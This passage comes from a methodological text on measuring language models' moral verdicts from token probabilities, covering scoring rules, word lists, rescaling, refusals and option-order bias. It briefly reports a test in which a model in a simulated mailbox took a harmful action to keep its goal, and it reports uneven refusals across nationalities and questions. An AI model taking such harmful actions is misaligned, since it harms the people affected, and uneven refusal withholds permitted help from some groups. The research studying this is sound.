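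The same study found that the mutual-information correction raised accuracy whenever the prompt omitted the options, but usually lowered it for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the two strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend showing lettered options to instruction-tuned models and leaving the probabilities uncorrected.

### Later tests of the correction

The models in both papers are now several generations old, but newer work suggests the same conclusion. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on English documents and another on Spanish translations of them. The two sets should have learned the same facts, so a difference in their test scores suggests a fault in the scoring. On an easy science test, the smallest English model outscored its Spanish counterpart by 5.3 percentage points under raw probability,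 5.9 after division by the number of characters, 8.0 after division by the number of tokens, and 4.4 under the mutual-information correction. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out their answers instead.

Translation could have lost some knowledge, so the researchers also trained an English model on documents translated into Spanish and back. It scored 4.4 points below the original English model on a sentence-completion test, although both had learned the same content in the same language. The researchers then generated up to five paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most probable wording. With this scoring, the back-translated model was 1.3 points ahead. Wording had similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, so scale doesn't remove the problem.

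Taking the most probable wording suits a test of knowledge, where one good wording is enough to show that the model knows the fact, but it suits a moral verdict less well. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.02 to "tell her", 0.02 to "warn her", 0.01 to "inform her" and 0.03 to "say nothing", which has no likely synonym. Comparing only the most probable wording of each action favours silence by 0.03 to 0.02, but adding up the wordings favours telling her by 0.05 to 0.03. Only the sum estimates how often the model would recommend each action, which is what Scherrer and colleagues' action likelihood measures.

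The correction may also lose value as models grow. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring rules during the training of 26 small base models and three larger ones. On one criterion, how clearly a model's score stood out from guessing, the mutual-information rule won 66 percent of its comparisons with other rules in the small models but only 17 percent in the larger ones. Dividing by the number of characters did best overall, by a small margin. Qian and colleagues treat the change as suggestive because they tested only three larger models.

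All these studies could check their scoring rules against correct answers or against expected progress in training. Neither check is available for a moral dilemma, and the choice of rule can greatly affect the result. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules picked the same option only 58 to 63 percent of the time. The researchers had committed to the mutual-information rule in advance. This precaution also makes sense in moral studies, because a researcher who tries several rules could otherwise keep the one that gives the most appealing verdicts.

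### Adding up a fixed list of words

Recent moral studies that do without option labels handle competition more directly. They list several words for each verdict and add up the probabilities. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used eight tokens with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts described an action and asked whether it was acceptable, in light of either a rule or the action's effects. The approving set, 𝒜, is "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes". The disapproving set, 𝒰, is "Unacceptable", "unacceptable", "No" and "no". The verdict is the log-odds between the two sets, where P stands for the summed probability of a set's four tokens:

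$$\log\frac{P(\mathcal{A})}{P(\mathcal{U})}$$

The researcher has to convert each logprob back into a probability, add the probabilities within each set, and then take the logarithm of each sum. Adding the logprobs directly would multiply the probabilities instead of summing them.

Shi chose log-odds because the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59 percent of the test examples, and at that level even a large relative change is hard to see in the probability itself. However, a large shift in log-odds may leave the verdict unchanged. When Shi altered the models' internal activity to change their judgments, the log-odds in ten examples about consequences moved by an average of 2.61, but none of the answers changed. A shift of that size can multiply the odds by almost 14, but it would raise a probability of 0.001 to only 0.013.

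*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* applies the longer lists of 14 approving and 14 disapproving words mentioned earlier to 14 open models. Its prompts are unfinished sentences such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is". Two priming sentences come first, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. They show the model that an evaluative word should follow, and they account for the rise in the share of such words reported earlier for Llama-3.2-1B.

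The study's main measure, approving minus disapproving probability, depends on how much total probability the listed words receive. If approving words have 0.40 and disapproving words 0.20, the difference is 0.20. If the sums are 0.02 and 0.01, the difference is only 0.01, though the ratio is two to one and the log-odds are 0.69 in both cases. For prompts without priming or the word "morally", where the listed words had only 2 to 3 percent of the probability, the researchers switched to log-odds. The models still leaned further toward approval for the better of two actions in 94 to 97 percent of pairs. A small share of the probability can therefore give a consistent signal, although it covers only a small part of what the model might write.

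### Who chooses the words

In a close case, the researcher's choice of which words to count can decide the verdict. Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities for the next word after "Warning the partner is morally": "justified" (0.10), "right" (0.06), "acceptable" (0.05), "wrong" (0.12), "unacceptable" (0.03), "unethical" (0.02) and "questionable" (0.05). If the researcher compares only "justified" with "wrong", the verdict is disapproval, by 0.12 to 0.10. If the researcher counts every word except "questionable", the verdict is approval, by 0.21 to 0.17. If "questionable" also counts as disapproval, the verdict is disapproval again, by 0.22 to 0.21.

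| Words counted | Approving | Disapproving | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "right" and "wrong" only | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.69 |
| Three words on each side | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| The same, with "questionable" added as disapproving | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.05 |

The last row compares a set of three words with a set of four. Using equal numbers of words, as both 2026 studies do, doesn't guarantee equal coverage, though it is easy to defend. Four common words can capture more of a verdict's probability than ten rare ones. A better check is to recompute the result after removing one word at a time, and to report any dilemma in which the sign changes.

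Words on the same side can also differ in meaning. "Permissible" is weaker than "right", and the longer lists include "sensible" and "foolish" because that study also covered prudence and etiquette. A model could give "foolish" a high probability because warning the partner exposes the doctor to legal risk, even if it would not classify the warning as immoral. The lists also miss negation. In "Warning the partner is not acceptable", the verdict depends on "not", which is in neither list. A researcher who sees "not" among the most likely tokens should read the probabilities for the token that follows it.

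The meaning of "yes" depends on the question. Shi's lists work because the prompts ask whether an action is acceptable. If the prompt asked whether warning the partner is unacceptable, "Yes" and "Unacceptable" would express the same verdict but be on opposite lists.

These choices matter less when a study compares two versions of a case. The November study subtracts the score of the worse action from that of the better one, using the same sentence frame for both, so a constant lean toward one list largely cancels out. In their main analysis, its researchers compared how strongly certain internal components affect moral and non-moral judgments. When they repeated it with an older list of ten words on each side, the ratio between the two effects stayed at 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and moved from 0.90 to 0.91 without it.

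A single verdict on the doctor's dilemma has no such protection, because any bias in the token list toward one answer directly affects the result. This effect may appear in Shi's accuracy figures. On questions about consequences, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged only 18 percent of the acceptable actions correctly. Shi attributes this to a bias from training on human ratings, but a general preference for "No" over "Yes" among the eight tokens could produce the same pattern.

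### Capitals, spaces and pieces of words

Which spelling variants to count depends on where the answer begins. At the start of a reply, a model may write "Acceptable" or "acceptable", and Shi counts both. In the middle of a sentence, the likely token is a lower-case word with a leading space, so a list of variants without spaces would miss nearly all the probability. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses consistent formatting, leading spaces that match the tokenizer, and several answer formats as a check. It does not apply a numerical correction. These measures prevent avoidable losses of probability to other spellings, but they can't recover probability that has gone to synonyms.

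Some words on a list may not be single tokens. The older ten-word lists contain the first token of each word, including duplicates. If a tokenizer splits "unjustified" into "unjust" and "ified", its first token is the same as that of "unjust", so that token's probability counts twice. A shorter fragment such as "un" would be worse, since "understandable" also begins with it. The newer lists avoid both problems because they contain only words that are single tokens in all three of the models' tokenizers.

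When the options are full texts of several tokens, raw probability favours the shorter text, as the section on answer formats showed. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens can overcorrect for this. Suppose "say nothing" has two tokens and a probability of 0.03, while "inform the partner of the infection" has six tokens and a probability of 0.001. The averages per token are −1.75 and −1.15, so the longer text scores higher, although the model is thirty times less likely to write it. Averaging often favours long phrases because their last words are easy to predict from the first ones.

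Holtzman and colleagues suggest one reason averaging still helps on many tests. If tokens are about equally common, a phrase's length is a rough guide to its neutral probability, so dividing by length has part of the same effect as their own correction. Neither adjustment combines the probabilities of a long answer's different wordings, which can vary for trivial reasons. In one of their examples, GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30AM" a log-probability of about −20 as the reason a bar closed, compared with −16 for "it was 3 AM", making the first about 55 times less likely even though the two answers are practically the same.

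Before adding up the probabilities of answers that are several tokens long, the researcher also has to check that no answer on the list is the beginning of another. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the total can't exceed one if this condition holds. In the doctor's case, "tell her" is the beginning of "tell her nothing", so the probability of "tell her" includes replies with the opposite verdict. Ending each answer with a full stop separates the two, but it also excludes "tell her today", which the researcher then has to list separately.

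## Rescaling to the valid answers and reporting what was left out

In the doctor's A/B table, warning the partner has a probability of 0.64 and keeping the confidence has 0.16, which leaves 0.20 for other replies. Many studies drop this remainder and rescale the two probabilities so that they sum to one.

### The formula in probabilities and in logits

Let P(a) be the summed probability of the answer tokens for verdict a, and let M again be the valid-answer mass. The verdict probability is

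$$q(a) = \frac{P(a)}{M}$$

For warning the partner, the rescaled probability is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. Qian and colleagues call the unscaled figure the answer probability and the rescaled one the conditional answer probability. The rescaled figure is conditional because it is the probability of "A" given that the reply opens with one of the two letters.

If each verdict has a single token, with logits z<sub>A</sub> and z<sub>B</sub>, the softmax denominators cancel. At a temperature of 1, this leaves the logistic function that Jaipersaud and Creager apply to the logit difference:

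$$q(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by e<sup>z<sub>A</sub></sup> gives the second. When a verdict has several tokens, the log-odds of the summed probabilities replace the logit difference. In the doctor's case the log-odds are 1.39, and 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.39</sup>) is again 0.80.

The two answer logits are enough to compute the verdict probability but not the valid-answer mass, which depends on every logit in the vocabulary. A researcher who saves only the logit difference can't later calculate how much probability the rescaling discarded.

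### What rescaling assumes

The figure of 0.80 is exact for replies that open with "A" or "B". A researcher who treats it as the model's verdict on the dilemma has to assume that the left-out replies would divide in the same ratio. Warning the partner would then gain 0.16 of the missing 0.20 and keeping the confidence would gain 0.04, for totals of 0.80 and 0.20. More generally, if a share s of the left-out mass favours verdict a, the total for a is P(a) + s(1 − M), which equals q(a) only when s equals q(a).

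Without the assumption, s can be anything from 0 to 1, so the total lies in the range

$$P(a) \;\le\; P(a) + s(1 - M) \;\le\; P(a) + 1 - M$$

For warning the partner, the range is 0.64 to 0.84. Its width is always 1 − M. The rescaled figure is near the top of the range because, under the assumption, most of the remainder goes to the leading verdict.

The option of warning the partner leads across the whole range, as the test by Wiegreffe and colleagues already showed. With two options, their test checks whether the leading answer's probability exceeds 0.5 before rescaling. A verdict probability above 0.5 after rescaling doesn't guarantee that an answer leads across the whole range.

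The assumption fails when refusals tend to favour one answer. A reply such as "I can't advise breaking a patient's confidence" opens with "I" and falls outside the answer set, yet it plainly favours silence. Suppose all the replies beginning with "I", which have a total probability of 0.12, favoured silence, and the other 0.08 divided four to one in favour of warning the partner. The total probability of warning would then be 0.704, so the rescaled 0.80 would be almost 0.10 too high.

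One-sided refusals can also create a false change between two measurements. Suppose retraining turns half of the model's recommendations to warn the partner into refusals and changes nothing else. The probability of warning falls from 0.64 to 0.32, the probability of keeping the confidence stays at 0.16, and the verdict probability drops from 0.80 to 0.67. The model seems to have moved toward confidentiality, although it recommends confidentiality as often as before.

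Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found refusals this uneven in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to a person with a mental health condition, and varied the person's nationality. Llama 3.1 refused in 43 of 60 responses about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. An audit that discards refusals would lose most of Llama's responses about North Koreans and a third of those about Americans.

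### The same verdict probability with more or less behind it

Very different readings can rescale to the same number. The table sets the doctor's example between two other invented cases.

| Case | Warn | Keep | Valid-answer mass | Verdict probability of warning | Range for warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every reply opens with a letter | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.784 to 0.804 |
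| The doctor's example | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| Almost no reply opens with a letter | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 to 0.99 |

The assumption hardly matters in the first case, as with the self-driving dilemmas of Kwon and colleagues, where the average mass was 0.984. In the last case, the verdict probability depends almost entirely on the assumption.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied a prompt that leaves the permitted answers with a total probability far below 0.05. The prompt quotes a multiple-choice reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many out of a hundred readers would answer correctly if given only a short note about the passage, and permits the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models usually started by answering the quoted question. On 64 test items, the five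 permitted numbers had a median total probability between 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> and 1 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, but rescaling their probabilities still produced a forecast.

The researchers used AUC to compare the forecasts with whether the model answered correctly when it read only the note. AUC is the chance that a correctly answered item gets a higher forecast than an incorrectly answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.49. When the researchers supplied the opening "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median mass rose above 0.99 in all three models and the average AUC rose to 0.62. A moral survey could go wrong in the same way if it quoted an ethics exam question, with its answer instruction, and then asked how most doctors would respond.

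The ratio can still be useful when the mass is small. Guo and colleagues also tested a widely used program that estimates a model's confidence by asking it whether a proposed answer is correct and reading the probability of "True". On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in the Qwen3 models. The unscaled probability of "True" separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.47. Rescaling it against "False" raised the AUC to 0.86, probably because the unscaled probability mostly reflects how likely the model is to use either word at all, and rescaling removes that effect.

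The failed forecast and the successful confidence score were both rescaled from almost no probability mass on the valid answers. Guo and colleagues could tell which one was right only by checking against known outcomes. A moral dilemma has no known outcome, so the probabilities alone can't establish whether a verdict based on a mass of 0.05 is sound.

### Refusals and other non-answers

Opinion surveys for people often record refusal as an answer of its own. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, carried this practice over to models. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models, and compared the answers with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Where a question had a "Refused" option, it got a letter like the others. The researchers rescaled the letters without refusal, and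 reported refusal separately as a share of all the listed letters. If E is the refusal option, the two quantities are

$$q(a) = \frac{P(a)}{\sum_{b \neq E} P(b)}, \qquad r = \frac{P(E)}{\sum_{b} P(b)}$$

Suppose the doctor's prompt offered a third option, C (decline to answer), and the model gave A 0.60, B 0.15 and C 0.15. The verdict probability of warning the partner would be 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, and the refusal probability would be 0.15/0.90 = 0.17. The remaining 0.10 is on tokens other than the three letters, and neither figure includes it.

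Santurkar and colleagues left refusal out of the opinion because of the way they compared models with people. Most of the survey options form a scale, such as four steps from "a great deal" to "not at all", which the researchers numbered in order. They then computed the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement along the scale that turns one distribution of answers, D<sub>1</sub>, into another, D<sub>2</sub>. For N options, the agreement on one question is

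$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1, D_2)}{N - 1}$$

and they averaged this over all questions. If everybody in the survey answers "a great deal", a model that always picks the next option scores 0.67 and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0. A hedge such as "neither" went in the middle of the scale, but a refusal has no natural place on it. On most topics, the models agreed with the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

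The researchers also checked the total probability of the listed answers other than refusal, and considered "at least 30% on average" reasonable. This is a weak standard, because a model that averages 0.30 has the other 0.70 of its probability on missing replies, and its measured opinions depend heavily on how those replies would have divided among the answers. A listed refusal option also misses refusals that a model puts in its own words. *My Answer is C* (2024) counted both kinds of refusal in written answers to questions from the same collection, and found that Llama2-7b-Chat refused up to 51.4 percent of the time.

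Scherrer and colleagues tried to prevent refusals instead, by instructing the models not to begin with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". They dropped any remaining invalid replies and, like Sauter and Schirmer, assigned a likelihood of 0.5 when a question form produced no valid reply. Under this rule, a single reply can change the estimate sharply. If nine of ten replies are refusals and the tenth is "A", the likelihood of A is 1, but if the tenth is also a refusal, it is 0.5. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) applies a similar rule to token probabilities, giving every option equal probability when no valid option has a usable value.

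### Separating how often a model answers from what it answers

Jaipersaud and Creager keep non-answers as a third category. In their test cases, a model must either take a harmful action or lose its assigned goal. A reply can take the harmful action (R), decline it (C), or do neither (O), for instance by passing the decision to someone else. Let L<sub>R</sub>, L<sub>C</sub> and L<sub>O</sub> be the probabilities of the three categories, which sum to one. Multiplying and dividing L<sub>R</sub> by L<sub>R</sub> + L<sub>C</sub> gives

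$$L_R = (L_R + L_C) \times \frac{L_R}{L_R + L_C}$$

The rate of the harmful action equals the probability that the model resolves the conflict times the share of resolutions that are harmful. This follows from the product rule for conditional probabilities, because every reply that takes the harmful action also resolves the conflict.

The identity also holds for answer tokens, where the valid-answer mass is the chance of resolving and the verdict probability is the share. In the doctor's case, both happen to be 0.80, which gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64.

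Reporting the probability of a valid answer separately from the rescaled probability matters most when the unscaled probability is low. An unscaled probability of 0.04 for warning the partner could be 0.05 × 0.80, from a model that rarely gives a letter but usually chooses warning when it does, or 1.00 × 0.04, from a model that always gives a letter and nearly always keeps the secret. In a simulated mailbox, Jaipersaud and Creager's model took the harmful action in 2.8 percent of runs, but 84 percent of runs never resolved the conflict, so roughly one in six of the resolved runs was harmful.

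The identity can fail when a researcher averages over several prompts. Suppose one wording of the doctor's case gives A 0.72 and B 0.18, and another gives A 0.02 and B 0.08. The masses are 0.90 and 0.10, and the verdict probabilities for A are 0.80 and 0.20. The average mass and the average verdict probability are both 0.50, so their product is 0.25, but the average unscaled probability of A is 0.37. Jaipersaud and Creager avoid this by averaging the unscaled probabilities before dividing, which in this example gives A a verdict probability of 0.37/0.50 = 0.74.

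The average of 0.74 pools the model's answers to both wordings, so the wording that draws more answers dominates it. The average of 0.50 gives each wording equal weight, even though one of them yields an answer only a tenth of the time.

### The trolley problem with and without the missing answers

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, gave more utilitarian answers to both than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich repeated their experiment with four OpenAI models and several new wordings.

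The original prompt names the problem without describing it. It includes the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no and give the number of deaths. Himmelreich sampled written replies, so his figures are frequencies, but they can be rescaled the same way. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his counts with the formulas above. All figures are percentages, and "yes" means sacrificing one person to save five.

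| Model and prompt | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal | Yes after rescaling | Range for yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lever, original (1,000 replies) | 30.3 | 20.7 | 35.3 | 13.7 | 59 | 30 to 79 |
| GPT-4o, lever, original, nine days later (100 replies) | 14 | 17 | 48 | 21 | 45 | 14 to 83 |
| GPT-4o, lever, case described | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini, footbridge, original | 2 | 12 | 0 | 86 | 14 | 2 to 88 |
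| o3-mini, footbridge, "No or Yes" | 2 | 46 | 0 | 52 | 4 | 2 to 54 |
| o3-mini, footbridge, case described | 71 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |

With the original prompt, GPT-4o gave a clear yes or no about half the time in the first run and less than a third of the time in the second. Its low rate of utilitarian answers came largely from the replies without a clear answer. When Himmelreich described the case instead of naming it, every reply was "yes". That result lies outside the range of 14 to 83 percent because the new wording changed the "no" replies as well as those without a clear answer. The range covers only how the left-out replies to a given prompt might divide between yes and no, so it can't replace testing other wordings.

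Asking o3-mini for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" produced 34 fewer refusals per hundred replies and 34 more answers of "no", while "yes" stayed at 2. If the missing replies had followed the ratio of the original answers, about 5 of the 34 would have been "yes". Putting "no" first may have favoured it, so the comparison is not a clean test. What replaces a refusal also depends on how the researcher removes it, since describing the case removed the refusals too but raised "yes" to 71.

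Himmelreich argues that non-answers must be "analyzed, not excluded". His evidence is that GPT-4o's non-answers rose from 49 to 69 percent in nine days, with the same model version and prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a larger swing on two questions about veterinary care. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in none of 480 trials when it had a set budget for reasoning, and in 471 to 479 with reasoning off or at low effort. Himmelreich doesn't count non-answers as evidence of a moral stance, but Santurkar and colleagues hold that any response to a subjective question, including a refusal, encodes an opinion.

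Such swings make it hard to read a refusal as a settled moral view. But GPT-4o's "yes" answers also fell by half in those nine days, so instability alone doesn't justify trusting the answers and disregarding the refusals. Researchers can record refusal as a separate outcome without first deciding whether it reflects a moral view. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) did this for 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and hardly anyone else, so an average of its answers would describe its behaviour toward that group only.

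Counting refusals in written replies requires a stated rule. Many of GPT-4o's replies opened with an apology and then discussed the dilemma without choosing, and Himmelreich classed these as unclear answers. A stricter rule would have raised the refusal rate in his first run from 13.7 to 43.6 percent, without changing the figures for yes and no. Small software details can also change the count. In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, Kashif and colleagues found that Llama refused prompts about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as prompts about Americans. Without a correction for curly apostrophes in "can't", their search would have missed 20 refusals, and the ratio would have been 1.15.

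### What to report

A study that rescales should publish each item's valid-answer mass next to its verdict probability, because an average can hide items where the model put almost no probability on the valid answers. In the forecasting test by Guo and colleagues, Mistral-7B with the supplied opening had a median mass of 0.99, but 7 of the 64 items were below 0.5 and the lowest was 0.002. Readers can use the mass and the verdict probability to recover the unscaled probabilities and work out the range.

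The study also needs a cut-off below which it flags an item as low-mass. Guo and colleagues use 0.5, the point below which most replies begin with something other than a permitted answer. This is lenient for a moral verdict. With a mass of 0.5 and a verdict probability of 0.80, the range runs from 0.40 to 0.90, so the left-out replies could reverse the verdict. The mass must be above 0.625 to rule that out, and at least 0.95 to keep the range no wider than 0.05. The researcher should fix the cut-off, like the scoring rule, before seeing any verdicts. Himmelreich recommends registering methods in advance, though he notes that he did not do so for his own study.

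A study should report its results both with and without the low-mass items. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in international conflicts, similarly repeats its main measure on pairs of responses without refusals or rejected premises. Suppose a survey has 100 dilemmas, of which 80 have a high mass and an average verdict probability of 0.70 for breaking a rule, while the other 20 have a low mass and an average of 0.30. The average is 0.62 with the low-mass items and 0.70 without them. The study should also list the 20 low-mass dilemmas. If most of them concern medical confidentiality, the figure of 0.70 describes the model's verdicts on other subjects and has little bearing on the doctor's case.

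## Correcting for option order and option labels

The prompt about the doctor lists warning the partner first and labels it A. A model that tends to pick the first option, or the letter A, would give this verdict a high probability regardless of the details of the case. The simplest check is to ask again with the options swapped, so that A means keeping the confidence and B means warning the partner.

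### Swapping the two options

Suppose that after the swap the model gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each (these numbers are also invented). The verdict probability of warning the partner then falls from 0.80 to 0.50, although the case is the same.

Let v be the log-odds of warning the partner without any pull toward A, and b the strength of that pull, also in log-odds. The pull favours warning in the original prompt and works against it in the swapped one. The log-odds of A over B in the two prompts are therefore

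$$v + b = \ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} = 1.386, \qquad b - v = \ln\frac{0.45}{0.45} = 0$$

The solution is v = b = 0.693, and the logistic function turns v into a corrected verdict probability of 0.667. The corrected odds are two to one in favour of warning the partner, and the pull toward A had doubled them to four to one. If A had received 0.80 of the rescaled probability again after the swap, v would have been zero, and the original 0.80 would have reflected only the pull toward A.

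Averaging the two verdict probabilities gives almost the same result, (0.80 + 0.50)/2 = 0.65. The gap widens when one reading is close to 0 or 1. For readings of 0.99 and 0.50, averaging the probabilities gives 0.745, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.909. The probability average estimates how often the model would choose the verdict if the order were random. Averaging the log-odds instead estimates the verdict with the pull removed, which is right only if the pull adds the same amount to the log-odds in both orders. With two options, both methods always favour the same verdict and differ only in how strongly they favour it.

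The valid-answer mass was 0.80 in one order and 0.90 in the other, so the researcher should rescale both readings before combining them. This makes the two orders count equally.

### Telling position bias from label bias

In both prompts, the option labelled A also comes first. The pull b is therefore the sum of a position bias and a label bias, and swapping the contents cannot separate the two. *PageRecall* (2026) had this problem with a system that chose D for 22 of 50 four-option questions. D was always the last option, so it was impossible to tell from the counts whether the system favored the letter or the position.

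Two more prompts, with the letters in reverse order, separate the order bias from the label bias. Let f be the bias toward whichever option comes first and g the bias toward the letter A. The last column gives invented values for the doctor's case.

| Prompt | First option | Second option | Log-odds of warning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Warn the partner | B. Keep the confidence | v + f + g | 1.39 |
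| 2 | A. Keep the confidence | B. Warn the partner | v − f − g | 0.00 |
| 3 | B. Warn the partner | A. Keep the confidence | v + f − g | 0.40 |
| 4 | B. Keep the confidence | A. Warn the partner | v − f + g | 1.00 |

If y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>4</sub> are the four values, then

$$v = \frac{y_1+y_2+y_3+y_4}{4}, \qquad f = \frac{y_1-y_2+y_3-y_4}{4}, \qquad g = \frac{y_1-y_2-y_3+y_4}{4}$$

This gives v = 0.70, f = 0.20 and g = 0.50, so most of the bias comes from the letter. The four values also let us check whether the three effects simply add up. If they do, (y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>3</sub> − y<sub>4</sub>)/4 should be zero, and here it is −0.003. A value far from zero would mean that the unusual lettering had itself changed the verdict.

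The first two prompts are enough to correct the verdict, because they give the same v as all four. A researcher needs the other two only to find the source of the bias, for example before deciding whether different labels would help.

### Early evidence on the two biases

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, compared the two biases in 20 models, including Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on three sets of exam-style questions. Llama 30B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1 to 68.2 percent when they moved every right answer to A, and fell to 41.2 percent when they moved them all to D.

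"Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors" reports a model's recall for each answer letter, which is the share of questions with that correct answer that the model gets right. If no letter has an advantage, the standard deviation of recall across letters is zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, separates the effect of the letter from that of the position. The deviation barely changed, to 5.1 points, which suggests that the bias comes mainly from the letters. When the letters were removed and the model wrote out its choice instead, the deviation fell to 1.0 point.

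Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause and that position bias varied irregularly with the model and the task. The averages across all 20 models support this less clearly, since removing the letters eliminated only about half of the deviation on MMLU (6.4 of about 12.4 points). In Llama 2 13B, the deviation rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because the two biases had partly cancelled each other out. Without the letters, the researchers had to score the open models by the length-adjusted probability of each option's text, so some of the remaining deviation may come from that scoring rule instead of position.

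The effect looked even more serious in opinion surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models' survey answers largely followed the labels and order of the options. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites a preference for "A" across 43 models, even when the options were in random order. According to Wasson and colleagues, models' apparent traits follow uniform distributions once a researcher corrects for option order and labels. In the doctor's case, that would mean a v of zero.

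### Order effects in current models

The models in those studies are several generations old, and large models now depend less on the order of the options when a question has a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answers on MMLU at A, B, C and D in turn and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With the same reasoning prompt in Chinese, however, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so these gaps combine label and position bias.

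Moral comparisons appear more fragile. In the ranking test by Wasson and colleagues, each of the five models judged every pair of violations in both orders, at six levels of severity. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 cases. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in three of its six cases, DeepSeek in one, and the other three models in none. In one set, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the sixth of seven in Grok's ranking. The count of 26 overstates the typical effect, because each ranking depends on 21 comparisons and one flipped choice between nearly tied violations can change it.

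Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, also used questions without a right answer. He asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve, and presented all 496 pairs in both orders. Nearly half of the clear choices by Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed when the options swapped places. The models gave written answers, one per order in each version of the question, so some of the changes may be chance. A model with no order bias that chose between two options at random, with equal odds, would change its choice half the time.

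Measurements on the newest closed-weight models show how large this chance component can be. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) put the same MMLU questions to three OpenAI models, with the answer options twice in one order and once in each of three others. The table gives the share of questions on which two replies differed.

| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
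|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The only model whose answers changed clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the same question was repeated was gpt-6-luna. A study that relies on written answers therefore needs to repeat questions with the options in the same order as a baseline. Reading token probabilities directly largely avoids the problem, because the result does not depend on which token the model samples.

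Averages over many questions can also hide order effects. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that using a single fixed order shifted the overall rate of abstaining by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8 percent of the items switched between abstaining and answering when the options changed position. *CCD-Bench* (2025), which offered 17 models ten possible answers to each of 2,182 cultural dilemmas, describes its order effects as negligible. But when the models chose the answer representing Confucian Asia, that answer was listed first 15.6 percent of the time, compared with an expected 10 percent. An effect of that size may hardly matter in a total over 17 models, but it could decide a close verdict on a single dilemma.

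### Rotating three labels over three actions

One swap is not enough when there are three actions, so *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) used three rotations, in which each action carried each label once. The paper tests whether a person's past conduct changes what a model does in that person's place, even when the conduct is irrelevant to the decision. In one case, the model plays Alex, who has received a €30 credit by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first describes something morally good, neutral or bad that Alex did last week.

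The study combined 120 sets of three such histories with 120 decisions to make 360 pairs. Eight open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters answered with a single label. La Cava and Tagarelli rescaled the probabilities of the three labels and took the log-odds of the most moral action against the other two together. They then averaged these log-odds over the rotations.

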